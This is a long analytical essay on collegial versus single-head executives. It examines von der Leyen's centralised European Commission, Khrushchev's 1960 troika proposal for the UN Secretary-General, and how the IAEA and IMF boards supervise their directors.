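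Calliess does not think this amounted to a real hierarchy. He compares the vice-presidents to team leaders, because they had no departments of their own and depended on the commissioners they were supposed to coordinate. They did need a commissioner's staff to draft a proposal, but they could stop one without any staff. The arrangement also meant that Juncker did not have to block proposals himself.

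Ursula von der Leyen kept the tiers when she took over in 2019. She gave three of her eight vice-presidents, Frans Timmermans, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, the title of executive vice-president and a policy area as well as a coordinating role. CEPS's *Why Ursula von der Leyen's second term is struggling* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Russack, describes these three as powerful figures who each controlled a major field. They plainly ranked above the other commissioners, but this inequality probably restrained the president, because each was strong enough to argue with her.

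### Von der Leyen's second college

The college that took office in December 2024 looks less hierarchical. Von der Leyen abolished the ordinary vice-presidents and doubled the number of executive ones to six. Russack argues that this weakened the title and that few if any of the six stand out. Eunews noted in March 2025 that the departure of Vestager, Thierry Breton and Josep Borrell had left von der Leyen free to act as she chose. A college can become more equal among its ordinary members while its president gains power over all of them. Baylis defines collegial leadership as having no single dominant member, so the gap between the president and the second most powerful member matters much more than the gaps among the other members.

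Breton's departure shows how much a president can influence nominations. Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, had criticised von der Leyen in public. France nominated him for a second term, but he resigned on 16 September 2024, writing in a public letter that she had asked France to withdraw his name and offered it a more influential portfolio in return. France then nominated Stéphane Séjourné, who became an executive vice-president.

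In *The Making of Ursula von der Leyen's Second Commission*, Dinan and Russack conclude that von der Leyen forced Breton out, though they add that personal and political tensions played a part. She had some legal basis for this, since governments adopt the list of commissioners by agreement with the incoming president. But she still needed the French president's consent, and she seems to have secured it by giving his next candidate a better job. When she asked each country to nominate both a man and a woman, nearly all of them sent one name, and the new college began with more men than her first one had. A president therefore appears able to remove a particular opponent but not to decide the overall makeup of the college.

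Once the commissioners are chosen, the president has more freedom in assigning their portfolios. Russack counts three commissioners who deal with migration and five who deal with the green transition, and sees this as a way to "divide and rule". Verfassungsblog's *New Structure, New Priorities* (2024), by the legal scholar Maria Patrin, traces the reporting lines. The health commissioner answers to two executive vice-presidents, while the French, Finnish and Spanish executive vice-presidents each oversee part of industry policy. The trade commissioner reports directly to the president on transparency, and the budget commissioner reports only to the president. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What the European Parliament should ask of future Commissioners* notes that von der Leyen put defence under herself, although it would normally come under the High Representative.

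Some overlap between portfolios is unavoidable with 27 commissioners, because EU policy does not divide into 27 separate fields. Whether or not it is intended, the overlap helps the president. When three commissioners share a subject, none of them can become the recognised authority on it, and someone else has to settle their disagreements. Patrin also expects the Commission's work to suffer, since a hierarchy is useful only if people know whom they report to.

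The Sunday Times' *Tariffs, net zero, Russia* (2025) quotes Charles Grant, head of the Centre for European Reform, a research institute, as saying that von der Leyen and the head of her cabinet, Björn Seibert, "take all the key decisions on all the key dossiers". He also said that the other commissioners are annoyed because they are seldom consulted. His criticism carries some weight because he admires her, calling her the most impressive president since Delors. The Irish Times' *Report card* (2025) reached a similar view after the second college's first year, finding that the other 26 commissioners struggled to be seen and heard and that no rival to the president had emerged.

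### Fast decisions

Centralisation had advantages in von der Leyen's first term. According to CEPS, she ran the Commission like a command centre during the pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission had hardly any powers over health when the pandemic began, yet it bought vaccines for the whole EU. It prepared sanctions so quickly that governments adopted several rounds within days of the invasion.

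It is hard to judge how much of this speed came from having one person in charge, because a crisis makes most bodies faster. The sanctions also needed the unanimous agreement of 27 governments, which gave it because they were alarmed. The ECB's Governing Council, a college almost as large as the Commission, also acted quickly in March 2020. The Commission's usual procedures would have been slow, but a college that met daily with good preparation might have been nearly as fast.

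The Commission also made a mistake during the pandemic by acting too fast. On 29 January 2021, while the EU was short of vaccines, it published rules on vaccine exports that would have overridden part of the Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland. It had not consulted the Irish government. After protests from Dublin, London and Belfast, it withdrew the override the same evening. In a proper discussion, the Irish commissioner, or almost anyone who had worked on Brexit, could have pointed out the danger.

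Russack is more concerned that an emergency style has become normal. Some critics argue that parts of the Green Deal, von der Leyen's climate programme, went ahead without proper impact assessments, which are studies of what a proposal would cost and achieve. They say the same of parts of the later "omnibus" bills, which loosen several laws at once. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of proposals. Commission departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on one of them, which dealt with companies' environmental reporting.

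Governments and companies that demanded quick relief from regulation are partly to blame. A more collegial Commission would have faced the same pressure but would have been more likely to resist the shortcut. A commissioner's experts find errors in a colleague's plan during consultation between departments, and objecting then is much easier than objecting in the college. If they have no time to check the plan, the Commission loses most of the benefit of having many members, as the jury theorem would predict for a group that copies its leader.

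The dispute over vaccine messages, known as Pfizergate, is about accountability more than quality. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, while the EU was negotiating its largest vaccine contract. When a journalist from the newspaper asked to see the messages, the Commission refused, saying it did not have them. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled that refusal because the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not find them.

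The missing messages show how a president can negotiate out of everyone else's sight, though they do not prove that anything improper happened, and the governments accepted the contract. The other 26 commissioners have equal votes, but they cannot supervise a conversation on the president's phone. A motion of censure based partly on the affair failed in Parliament by 360 votes to 175 in July 2025, and two more motions failed that October. Many members disliked von der Leyen's conduct but did not want to bring down the whole Commission, least of all together with the far right. Censure, the threat of which brought down Santer's college, is too severe a penalty for most offences.

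### Do the treaties allow a presidential Commission?

Nicolas Schmit of Luxembourg, commissioner for jobs in von der Leyen's first college, is the most persistent critic to have served in the Commission. He told Politico in February 2026 that the commissioners had largely fallen silent under a centralised, presidential system that suits neither the college nor Europe, as reported in BB.LV's *Former Eurocommissioner Criticizes von der Leyen Harshly* (2026). He also complained of a lack of real strategic debate, according to The European Conservative's *Former EU commissioner*.

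Schmit has reasons to judge von der Leyen harshly. He was the Socialists' lead candidate against her in 2024, and he did not get a second term as commissioner. But he was already criticizing her while he served under her. Leali (2024) reported in May of that year that he thought she involved commissioners too little in decisions, and that others had accused her throughout her term of relying on a close group of advisers. His account of her first college is partisan but first-hand, whereas he has seen the second only from outside.

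The best reply to critics of the president's growing power is that the EU's governments chose it. Verfassungsblog's *La Commission, c'est moi?* (2024), by the legal scholar John Cotter, responds to a claim by another scholar, Alberto Alemanno, that von der Leyen was completing a presidential takeover. Cotter agrees that the president has gained power but denies that this violates the treaties. The president takes office before the other members, must agree to the list of names, and can later reshuffle or dismiss them. The plan to shrink the college also suggests that the treaty's drafters wanted a president who could manage it. Cotter accepts that majority voting and collective censure fit a body of equals better. He thinks the treaties contain two rival ideas of the Commission and leave the choice between them to politics.

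He also sees some benefits. One person can run a "comically bloated" college more efficiently, and the public has someone to hold responsible, as Hamilton also argued. The second benefit depends on how people can punish the president. Voters do not elect the president directly, and Parliament can remove the president only by dismissing the other 26 commissioners too.

Patrin accepts most of Cotter's reading but points out that the same Article 17(6) requires the president to organise the Commission so that it acts "consistently, efficiently and as a collegiate body". She takes this to mean leaving room for debate and even opposition. Cotter accepts that the duty exists but doubts that anyone could enforce it. He is probably right, because under *BASF* a court can check whether the college adopted a text, but it has no comparable test for whether the members had a real say.

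The design could be legal and still not work. A joint decision still needs 14 votes, so 14 commissioners could defeat any proposal at the next meeting. Von der Leyen therefore does not dominate the Commission in the strict sense that nobody inside can stop her. But those commissioners would first have to organize without control of the agenda, the staff or the preparatory meetings, and each would risk losing a portfolio. Even a unanimous college cannot remove its president. Commissioners still have equal votes, but most of the conditions that make people willing to use them are gone.

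### The Commission in late 2026

The trend had not reversed by the end of 2026. In June, Atlantico's *« La Commission, c'est moi »* (2026) reported that the secretary-general's office would gain nine senior posts, and interpreted this as further centralisation at the commissioners' expense. In September, von der Leyen offered Canada the first "associate membership" of the EU in her annual speech to Parliament. Encompass' *We need to talk about Ursula von der Leyen…*, a hostile commentary, complains that she seems to have consulted nobody and did not define the term. Only the member states can create such a status, so the offer does not bind them, but she made it in front of the Canadian prime minister, and it would now be embarrassing for them to refuse. Draghi had put his colleagues in a similar position in 2012.

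The Commission is also carrying out the largest review of its own organisation since the reforms that followed Santer's fall. A group of outside experts led by Catherine Day, a former secretary-general, published nine recommendations on 26 October. According to Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026), they include cutting the number of agencies, opening senior posts to outsiders and making more use of AI. Atlantico's *Ursula von der Leyen veut inventer l'hyper présidence de la Commission européenne* (2026) describes the reform as a threat to collegiality. It may be, but the experts were reviewing the civil service, and appointing more outsiders to senior posts would strengthen the president only if the president's office controlled the appointments.

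The European Commission says the final recommendations are due by the end of the year. Piotr Serafin will present them to the president and the college. He is the budget commissioner, the one who reports to von der Leyen alone.

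## Why did the United Nations reject a three-person executive?

The European Commission began as a college and gradually moved towards rule by its president. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed the opposite change at the United Nations, with three people replacing the Secretary-General. The dispute began in the Congo, which became independent from Belgium on 30 June that year. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened and the rich province of Katanga had announced its secession. The Congolese government asked the UN for help. The Security Council, including the Soviet Union, voted to authorise Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance.

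In September the Congo's president, Joseph Kasavubu, and its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, each tried to dismiss the other. UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station, which hurt Lumumba more, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from across the river. The Soviet Union backed Lumumba. According to United Nations records, a delegate from the Soviet bloc told the General Assembly on 19 September that UN commanders and officials had become "accomplices in the colonialist conspiracy".

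### Three men for three groups of states

As a remedy, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the Assembly in New York on 23 September to replace the Secretary-General with an executive of three people (Khrushchev, 1960, *Speech by Mr. Khrushchev, Chairman of the Council of Ministers*). One would represent the members of the Western military alliances, one the socialist states and one the neutral states. Diplomats soon called the plan the troika, after the Russian sled drawn by three horses.

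The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records Khrushchev's second speech on the subject, on 3 October. He argued that the UN still reflected the world of 1945. By his count, the socialist states now had more than 1 billion of the world's 3 billion people, and the new neutral states had over 1 billion more. Yet a single man, he said, interpreted and carried out the decisions of the Assembly and the Security Council for everybody. He said that there had never been any saints on earth, and that nobody could be impartial between three groups with such different interests.

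Khrushchev's argument was strongest where he applied it to his own side. He thought the socialist countries could supply an excellent Secretary-General, but he conceded that the Western powers would have no faith in such a man and that this "would be understandable". He then asked why they expected the Soviet Union to trust their candidate. The day after his first speech, he made the same point to Gamal Abdel Nasser, president of the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria). According to the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), he also said that Hammarskjöld was far from the worst candidate, and that the Soviet Union would not have objected to him as the Western member of the three.

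Khrushchev did sometimes blame Hammarskjöld personally. A month after Lumumba's enemies murdered him in January 1961, Khrushchev (1961) told his party's Central Committee what to write in a letter to Asian and African governments. In these directions, *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, he said that Hammarskjöld had killed Lumumba. But he also insisted that anyone else in the post would be a stooge of the same powers as long as the structure stayed the same.

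Khrushchev had some grounds for thinking that the West controlled the post of Secretary-General. In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, and offered to vote for any other candidate. The United States insisted on Lie, and the Assembly extended his term for three years despite the veto. Khrushchev had weaker grounds for saying that Hammarskjöld represented the Western powers. Hammarskjöld came from Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, and Khrushchev had listed Sweden among the neutral countries in his first speech. The Soviet Union had also allowed Hammarskjöld's appointment twice.

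Khrushchev's concern about who would command an international armed force is harder to dismiss. East and West were discussing general disarmament, after which such a force would keep the peace. If the Secretary-General commanded it, Khrushchev said, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience, and capitalists, communists and neutrals had different ideas of what conscience required. He told Nasser that he would rather live with the threat of missiles than with an international force under American command. He saw the UN operation in the Congo as an early example of the danger.

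The Soviet Union came to regret its vote but could do little under the UN's rules to reverse its effect. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a new instruction, so any one of them can keep an old mandate in force by blocking its repeal. The General Assembly could also have intervened, but it had just endorsed Hammarskjöld's actions. The UN Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General. A Secretary-General with a broad mandate and the support of one permanent member is therefore freer than the formal position, as a servant of the Council, suggests.

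Khrushchev expected people to say that three men would paralyse the UN. He replied that their task would be to find wise decisions, meaning ones that took account of all three groups. He added that one-sided decisions would be unrealistic anyway, because the Western powers were no longer strong enough to impose them. The second point is serious and resembles the trade-off that Rittberger and colleagues describe, in which states comply better with decisions they have agreed to. But in the first point he described only what the three men ought to do, and not what would happen to 15,000 or so soldiers in the field if the three failed to agree.

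### Hammarskjöld refuses to resign

Khrushchev had also said that if Hammarskjöld lacked the courage to resign, the Soviet Union would draw its own conclusions. Hammarskjöld (1960), in *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov*, a speech he gave the same afternoon, replied that the issue was the institution, not the man. He said a Secretary-General should leave if he weakened the executive and stay if the executive needed him. He argued that resigning would leave the UN without an effective executive, because the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not elect a successor and would insist on the troika.

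He added that all the other countries, unlike the great powers, needed the UN for their protection, and that he would stay for as long as those countries wished. The delegates gave him an ovation.

Hammarskjöld's reply was effective, but his reason for staying has an awkward consequence. If a head should stay whenever the members cannot agree on a replacement, then disagreement about the head keeps him in office. Hammarskjöld addressed this by promising to resign if the smaller states wanted him to, but no rule would have held a less scrupulous man to that promise.

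### A veto for each bloc

When Khrushchev described the new executive, he did not say how its three members would vote. If they had decided by majority, the neutral member would have settled every question on which the other two disagreed, which the Soviet Union would hardly have wanted. According to TIME, Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator in talks on banning nuclear tests, said that a neutral had caught his government out at the UN and that it would not let this happen again. The magazine described the troika as a veto for the Russians at every step. When Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he called the troika a basic, non-negotiable position.

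The Soviet Union could already veto a new operation in the Security Council and block the appointment of a Secretary-General. The troika would have added a veto over carrying out the Council's decisions. A bloc could have voted for an operation in July and halted it in September by having its member of the troika refuse to sign an order for aircraft. The neutral states, which had no permanent seat on the Council, would also have gained a veto, so they could have blocked even an action that both superpowers wanted.

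Hammarskjöld (1961) explained why this would do so much damage in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave at Oxford on 30 May 1961. Governments often agree on very little, he said, and their resolutions express only that minimum. The Council's basic mandate for the Congo was a single paragraph, under which he was to help the central government, in consultation with it, until the national forces could do their job. This gave him little guidance when the government split into rival centres, each backed by different member states.

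Hammarskjöld asked the Security Council several times to interpret the mandate it had given him, but the members often knew they could not agree and left the problem to him. A Secretary-General could avoid criticism by doing nothing until they decided, but he thought the Charter did not allow this, because the Council's resolution remained in force. Three executives representing the disagreeing states would have had the same disagreement within the Secretariat, with nobody left to settle it.

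A Secretary-General who decides what the members could not decide is making policy that some of them oppose. Hammarskjöld admitted that he sometimes had to act against the views of at least some member states. A single head may do things that the organisation would never have approved. Whether that is worse than the inaction that unanimity too often produces depends on the case. In the Congo, foreign troops were already in the country, so doing nothing would have favoured whichever side was best armed.

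### Members loyal to their bloc

In April 1961 Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Hammarskjöld started his lecture from this claim. If it was true, he said, the world was back in 1919, because both the League of Nations and the UN had depended on an impartial civil service.

Maurice Hankey, a British official, drew up the first plan for the League of Nations' secretariat. Nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, would take turns serving the League's Council under a Secretary-General. Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, created an international staff instead. Article 100 of the UN Charter kept this principle by forbidding officials to seek or receive instructions from any government. The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that proposed this rule.

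The troika would have conflicted with that article. Khrushchev told Nasser that each group would choose its own secretary-general, and a person whose job is to represent a group has to listen to it. A secretary-general who agreed to a sensible compromise against the group's wishes could expect to lose the post.

States did not fit neatly into the plan's three groups. King Hussein of Jordan spoke directly after Khrushchev on 3 October. Jordan belonged to no Western alliance, but Hussein rejected neutralism and said his country had chosen the free world. He also accused the United Arab Republic, a leading neutral state, of trying to destroy Jordan. A few weeks earlier, Jordan's prime minister had been killed by a bomb in his desk. Hussein would hardly have trusted a neutral member of the executive who had the confidence of Nasser, the United Arab Republic's president.

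Hammarskjöld's view of neutrality was more modest than his critics assumed. He said an official may have sympathies and ideals but must know what they are and keep them from influencing official acts, as a judge does. At a press conference two weeks later, he agreed that in a deep sense there might be no neutral individuals, but claimed there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

Governments still have to find the right kind of man, and they cannot see whether he is checking himself. The comparison with judges also helps Hammarskjöld's opponents a little, since a losing party can usually appeal and the highest courts normally sit as panels. But he relied on more than integrity. He said that the Charter and past resolutions narrowed his choices, and that he consulted governments privately through their missions in New York. For the UN force in Egypt and the operation in the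 Congo, he also had advisory committees of the governments most concerned, whose political positions differed widely. These committees gave him much of his guidance, but none of their members could stop him, so they did not provide the guarantee that the Soviet Union wanted.

### The loss of initiative

The United States at first considered giving the UN both a president and a secretary-general, but the Charter combined the two jobs. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring any threat to peace to the Security Council, and lawyers infer from it a right to make inquiries and conduct quiet diplomacy. A committee of three could have held the same right, but it could have used that right against a bloc's interests only if the bloc's representative agreed. A government in a dispute with Moscow also would not have confided in an office that included a Soviet representative.

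The Assembly and the Council had come to depend on a Secretary-General who could act quickly. In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld to plan a UN force, then to organise and send it. In 1958 the Council told him to send observers to Lebanon urgently. In each case somebody had to choose the contingents, negotiate with the host government and issue orders.

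Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, objected to a three-person executive about an hour after Khrushchev's second speech. He thought the Assembly or the Council should set broad policy, and that an executive that had to take "frequent and rapid decisions" should have the authority to act within it. An executive that pulled in different directions, he argued, could not work adequately or quickly. He agreed with Khrushchev that the UN's structure favoured Europe and the Americas, and suggested that the Secretary-General consider organisational changes. But he opposed amending the Charter because he thought it would start a fight at a bad time.

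Nehru's opposition to the troika is better evidence against it than the Western governments' opposition, because India was in the group of countries to which Khrushchev was offering a third of the executive. According to Nasser, the American and British foreign ministers, Christian Herter and Lord Home, also opposed the plan, but they would have done so in any case because it threatened their influence. King Hussein saw the plan as a thinly disguised attempt to destroy the UN, which he called the only hope of small nations.

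Nasser did not openly reject Khrushchev's proposal, but he did not accept his diagnosis of the problem either. He told Khrushchev that a Secretary-General's conduct depends on the powers the Council grants and on the people who carry out the orders. Nasser's own troops in the Congo had refused an order from the UN command to fire on Congolese soldiers and seize an airfield. On this view, narrower mandates and a more varied staff would do more good than adding two more executives.

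### A veto over inspections

The Soviet Union soon made the same demand in talks on nuclear testing. Since 1958 it had been negotiating with the United States and Britain in Geneva on a treaty to ban nuclear tests and create an international body to detect violations. It had already agreed that a single, impartial administrator would run this body, but on 21 March 1961 it proposed a council of three instead, with one member each for the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries. According to the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1961), the council could act only if all three members agreed.

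The airgram contains a memorandum by John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, who thought the proposal in effect nullified independent inspection. The objection to the veto is strongest for a test-ban organisation, because a state that had secretly exploded a bomb could have blocked the inquiry into its own explosion. At the UN, a bloc's representative might block an operation that harmed the bloc's interests.

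The American negotiators did not know why the Soviet Union had made the demand. Three days later, Dean offered five explanations in a telegram, *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, and called them purely speculative. The Soviet Union might want the United States to break off the talks and take the blame, or it might want a pretext to end them itself. It might be trying to gain time or win concessions on the number of inspections. It might fear that a single administrator would become a precedent for general disarmament. Or it might feel uncomfortable accepting a single administrator in Geneva while opposing a single Secretary-General in New York.

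Dean told the Soviet negotiators that they did not need a veto because the West had offered them parity on the commission that would supervise the administrator. Each side would have four seats and the neutral states three, so under simple majority rule neither side could have won a vote without at least two of the neutrals. This would have protected the Soviet Union from a hostile majority of Western states, but not from a neutral who took the Western side, which Tsarapkin said he wanted to avoid.

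The two sides never resolved the question. On 28 November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a new treaty, and the following March Tsarapkin refused to negotiate on any other basis, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* (1962). TIME's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum* describes the Soviet draft as four paragraphs long, with an immediate ban on all tests and no international control. Perhaps the Soviet government had objected more to the inspectors than to who directed them. The treaty the three powers signed in 1963 exempted underground tests and created no control body.

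### The Soviet retreat

At the UN, the debate moved from the post of Secretary-General to the posts just below it. In June 1961 a committee of eight experts reported on how to reorganise the Secretariat. Its members from Ghana, the United Arab Republic and India wanted to keep one Secretary-General and add three deputies from the three blocs, to represent "the main political trends in the world today". On 3 July Hammarskjöld rejected this proposal, along with the Soviet demand to divide all posts equally among the blocs. The Press' *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (1961) reports that he considered such a grouping contrary to the Charter and to the principle of wide geographical distribution.

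He proposed five assistants for political matters and nine for administration. One of the five would come from the United States, one from the Soviet Union and three from countries outside the blocs. He was willing to consider where his senior advisers came from, but he would not let anyone else choose them or share his responsibility.

Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his plane crashed on the way to a meeting with the leader of Katanga. The Soviet Union suggested promoting three existing under-secretaries (a Russian, an American and an Indian) to run the UN together. Kennedy objected that a troika had three horses but only one driver. He also gave Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, a copy of a Russian fable in which a swan, a pike and a crayfish try to pull a cart and fail to move it.

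Within about two weeks the Soviet Union accepted a single acting Secretary-General. According to TIME, it now wanted three assistants whom he would have to consult on every issue, which the magazine called a vestigial veto. A duty to consult is much weaker than a veto if the head may ignore the advice. But the Soviet Union also wanted him to declare in advance that he would act "in agreement" with his under-secretaries, which would in effect have restored the troika.

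| Proposal | Who would hold the top post | Role of the officials below |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, September 1960 | Three people, one from each group of states | Not specified |
| Experts from Ghana, the United Arab Republic and India, June 1961 | One Secretary-General | Three deputies, one from each bloc, working under him |
| Hammarskjöld, July 1961 | One Secretary-General | Five political and nine administrative assistants |
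| Soviet Union, autumn 1961 | One acting Secretary-General | Three assistants at first, whom he must consult |
| United States, autumn 1961 | One Secretary-General with freedom of action | Five assistants, whom he may consult |
| Settlement, November 1961 | U Thant, as acting Secretary-General | He decides how many |

Both sides agreed on U Thant, Burma's representative at the UN, but spent four more weeks arguing over whether he should have four, five, six or seven assistants. On 1 November Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, suggested letting Thant choose the number himself. Two days later the Security Council recommended Thant unanimously and the Assembly appointed him by 103 votes to none.

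The Soviet Union had a practical reason to give way. The United States and Britain argued that the Assembly could fill the vacancy without the Council, which would have deprived the Soviet Union of its veto over the choice, much as in 1950. Few neutral states were on its side, so it probably did better by helping to choose a single Secretary-General than by continuing to demand a three-person executive.

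Khrushchev soon benefited from having a Secretary-General who could act alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Thant asked him to suspend arms shipments, and Kennedy to suspend the American blockade, for a few weeks. Khrushchev welcomed the appeal, which helped him save face. A three-person executive could not have sent it without the consent of a Soviet and a Western representative, whose governments were close to war. In November the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, still said that only a troika suited the real world, but he voted for Thant because Thant had helped in the crisis. The State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations* records Thant's appointment to a full term ending in November 1966.

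### Majority votes and independent members

The UN's members rejected a plan for three representatives who each had a veto. The objection to the veto would not apply to a college of independent members who decide by majority, because one dissenter could not block a decision. The objection about loyalty would largely not apply either, provided that the members were in fact independent. The objection about initiative would also be weaker, because a well-prepared college can act in one evening, as the European Central Bank's Governing Council did in March 2020. But a college still has to meet before it can act, and quiet diplomacy is easier for one person.

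No organisation tried the troika, so its critics were predicting how it would work. Their predictions were probably right, given how often the same blocs had deadlocked in the Security Council. But they don't show how nine people with no duty to any bloc would behave.

An earlier decision is stronger evidence against colleges in general. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the Charter, some delegations proposed that the members elect deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents said that such deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them, which would dilute the Secretary-General's responsibility and make the staff less efficient and less independent. According to Hammarskjöld's lecture, the drafters also "squarely rejected" a cabinet system, which would have divided the work of the top post among several people. Hamilton's argument about blame is similar,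 and it applies whether or not anyone has a veto. The great powers, however, could safely favour a single head because each of them had a veto over who it would be.

A college that decided by majority vote would not have given the Soviet Union what it wanted. Khrushchev denied that members could be independent, so his government might well have distrusted nine neutral members as much as one. Members from different countries could at least have watched each other and objected to a biased order before it went out. But most of the Assembly supported Hammarskjöld's conduct in the Congo, and a college that reflected the Assembly would probably have outvoted the member who argued the Soviet case.

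## Can a strong board keep a single director in check?

The UN kept its single Secretary-General, although the Security Council could neither dismiss him nor easily change his instructions. Some other international bodies put a stronger board above their director. If that works, an organisation can have the speed of a single director without having to trust that person very much.

### What a board needs

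A board's most obvious power over a director is dismissal. A board that can easily dismiss its director may never have to, because the director will try to keep its confidence. The legal power to dismiss is not always enough, since staff and investors may side with the director, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023. A board that appoints the director can also choose somebody it trusts, and if the director wants a second term, the board gains influence as the first term runs out.

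A board can stop a large new undertaking by refusing to fund it, but the budget is a poor way to correct a director's conduct. Most boards vote on money only once every year or two, and refusing it hurts programmes that the members want.

Under a rule of prior approval, the director may not make a loan, sign a contract or start an operation until the board agrees. This prevents the director from acting first and leaving everyone else to accept the result. But it works only if the board can meet quickly. A board that meets a few times a year must either hold up urgent business or let the director handle it alone.

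The board also has to understand what it is approving. Its own staff can check the director's papers, and direct access to records and employees can show what the papers leave out. Each of these powers is worth little without the others. The power to dismiss a director quickly, for example, does little good if the board learns of misconduct two years after it happens.

### Two charters

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and reviews its members' economic policies. Like the IAEA, it has a single head under a board, but the two bodies' founding texts give their boards quite different powers.

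The IAEA's Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the agency's functions and makes the Director General chief administrator for a four-year term. The Board elects its own chair, adopts its own rules of procedure and decides when to meet. It also sets the rules for hiring, paying and dismissing staff, and approves each project for which a state wants the agency's help.

No express rule covers dismissal, so a Board that had lost confidence in a Director General could argue that its "control" over the post includes dismissal, or it could wait for the term to end. Many members would have left the Board by then, because 22 of the 35 states serve for two years and 20 of those cannot immediately return in the same category. The Board also lacks its own staff. An early 2017 copy of the IAEA's *Offices Reporting to the Director General* listed both the secretariat that serves the Board and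 the internal oversight office under the Director General.

The IMF's Executive Board works at headquarters in Washington all year. Each director represents one country or a group of countries, and their votes depend on those countries' financial shares. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, the managing director has a five-year contract that the board may renew.

Under the IMF's rules, the managing director "shall cease to hold office when the executive board so decides". The board does not need to show misconduct, go to court or seek a vote of the full membership. Central Banking's *IMF could remove Strauss-Kahn from post if required* pointed to this clause after police in New York arrested Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then managing director, in May 2011. He resigned within days, so the board never had to use it.

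| | IAEA | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 35 states, one vote each | 25 directors (24 until 2024), with weighted votes |
| Meetings | Generally five times a year | In continuous session |
| Chair | A member whom the Board elects | The managing director, who votes only to break a tie |
| Appointment of the head | Board, with the General Conference's approval, for four years | Executive Board, for five years |
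| Dismissal of the head | No express rule in the articles on the Board and staff | Whenever the Board decides |
| Prior approval | Projects that states request | Loans and nearly all policies |
| Staff serving the board | A secretariat under the Director General | Directors' own offices, and a secretary's department under the managing director |

On paper, the IMF's board is the stronger of the two in almost every respect, except that the managing director, whom it supervises, chairs its meetings.

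### The IMF's board at work

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, set up in 2001, does not answer to the managing director. The Board created the office and appoints its head, but the office's most thorough study of the Board, *Governance of the IMF* (2008), was critical of it. The study drew on interviews and on surveys of governments, senior staff, and past and present Board members.

The evaluators thought effectiveness was the best feature of the IMF's governance. In a major crisis, the managing director and staff work out a rescue by telephone with a few senior officials from the governments most involved, often those of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Management takes the plan to the Board only after these officials have tentatively agreed on it. This lets the IMF arrange a very large loan in a fraction of the time its formal procedures would take. But most members see the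 plan only when it is ready for approval, and there are rarely minutes of the conversations that settled it.

Accountability was the weakest feature. The IMF had no agreed standards for judging a managing director and no regular review. The Board's role in choosing managing directors had been a formality, because a few governments decided in private. More than three quarters of Board members thought the Board did too little to hold management to account.

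The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on how the Board used its time. The Board met for nearly 400 hours a year and spent about half of them on individual countries. On average, only four of the 24 directors and four of their deputies came to those discussions, and advisers filled the other 16 seats. Only a fifth of Board members thought the Board added significant value to the regular reviews of countries' policies, and about as many thought it added nothing or made them worse. The evaluators wanted the Board to leave more of the daily business to others and concentrate on supervision. A director who has voted for a loan has some reason not to look for faults in it, and the evaluators thought that taking part in daily business made the Board a less independent judge.

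The Board's members were also inexperienced. Half of the directors served for less than 23 months, and directors said a newcomer needs six months to a year to become fully effective. A typical director was therefore fully effective for between 11 and 17 months. The directors had 240 staff, more than 9 percent of the IMF's total, but only 15 percent of directors said they had wide latitude in choosing their senior advisers.

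In the survey, 36 percent of Board members said they could only rarely, or only on some issues, criticise staff and management without fear of repercussions. Among directors from low-income countries the figure was 67 percent. A poor country may soon need a loan whose terms the staff will draft, so its director has good reason to avoid annoying them.

The IMF made some changes after this, including a yearly exchange in which the directors give the managing director feedback on performance, but these changes did not settle the matter. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a decade of evaluation* (2014) lists the Board's guidance and oversight among the five most common problems in the office's first 20 evaluations.

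Ten years after its first study, the office returned to the subject in *Governance of the IMF* (Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams, 2018). It reports that many directors still thought management dominated decisions because it controlled the agenda and had better access to staff and information. Any director has the right to put an item on the agenda, but several described having trouble doing so. Some also thought the department that organises Board meetings mainly served management. Directors' typical time in office had fallen to about 21 months.

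The Board's own choices caused some of this weakness. In 2016 a few directors wanted to create committees on risk and on human resources, which would have let the Board see more closely how management ran the institution. Neither the managing director nor most of the other directors supported the idea. The directors also unanimously refused to withdraw from day-to-day decisions, because they thought they could enforce a policy only by taking part in applying it. This is a fair answer to the evaluators of 2008, but it does not solve the directors' shortage of time.

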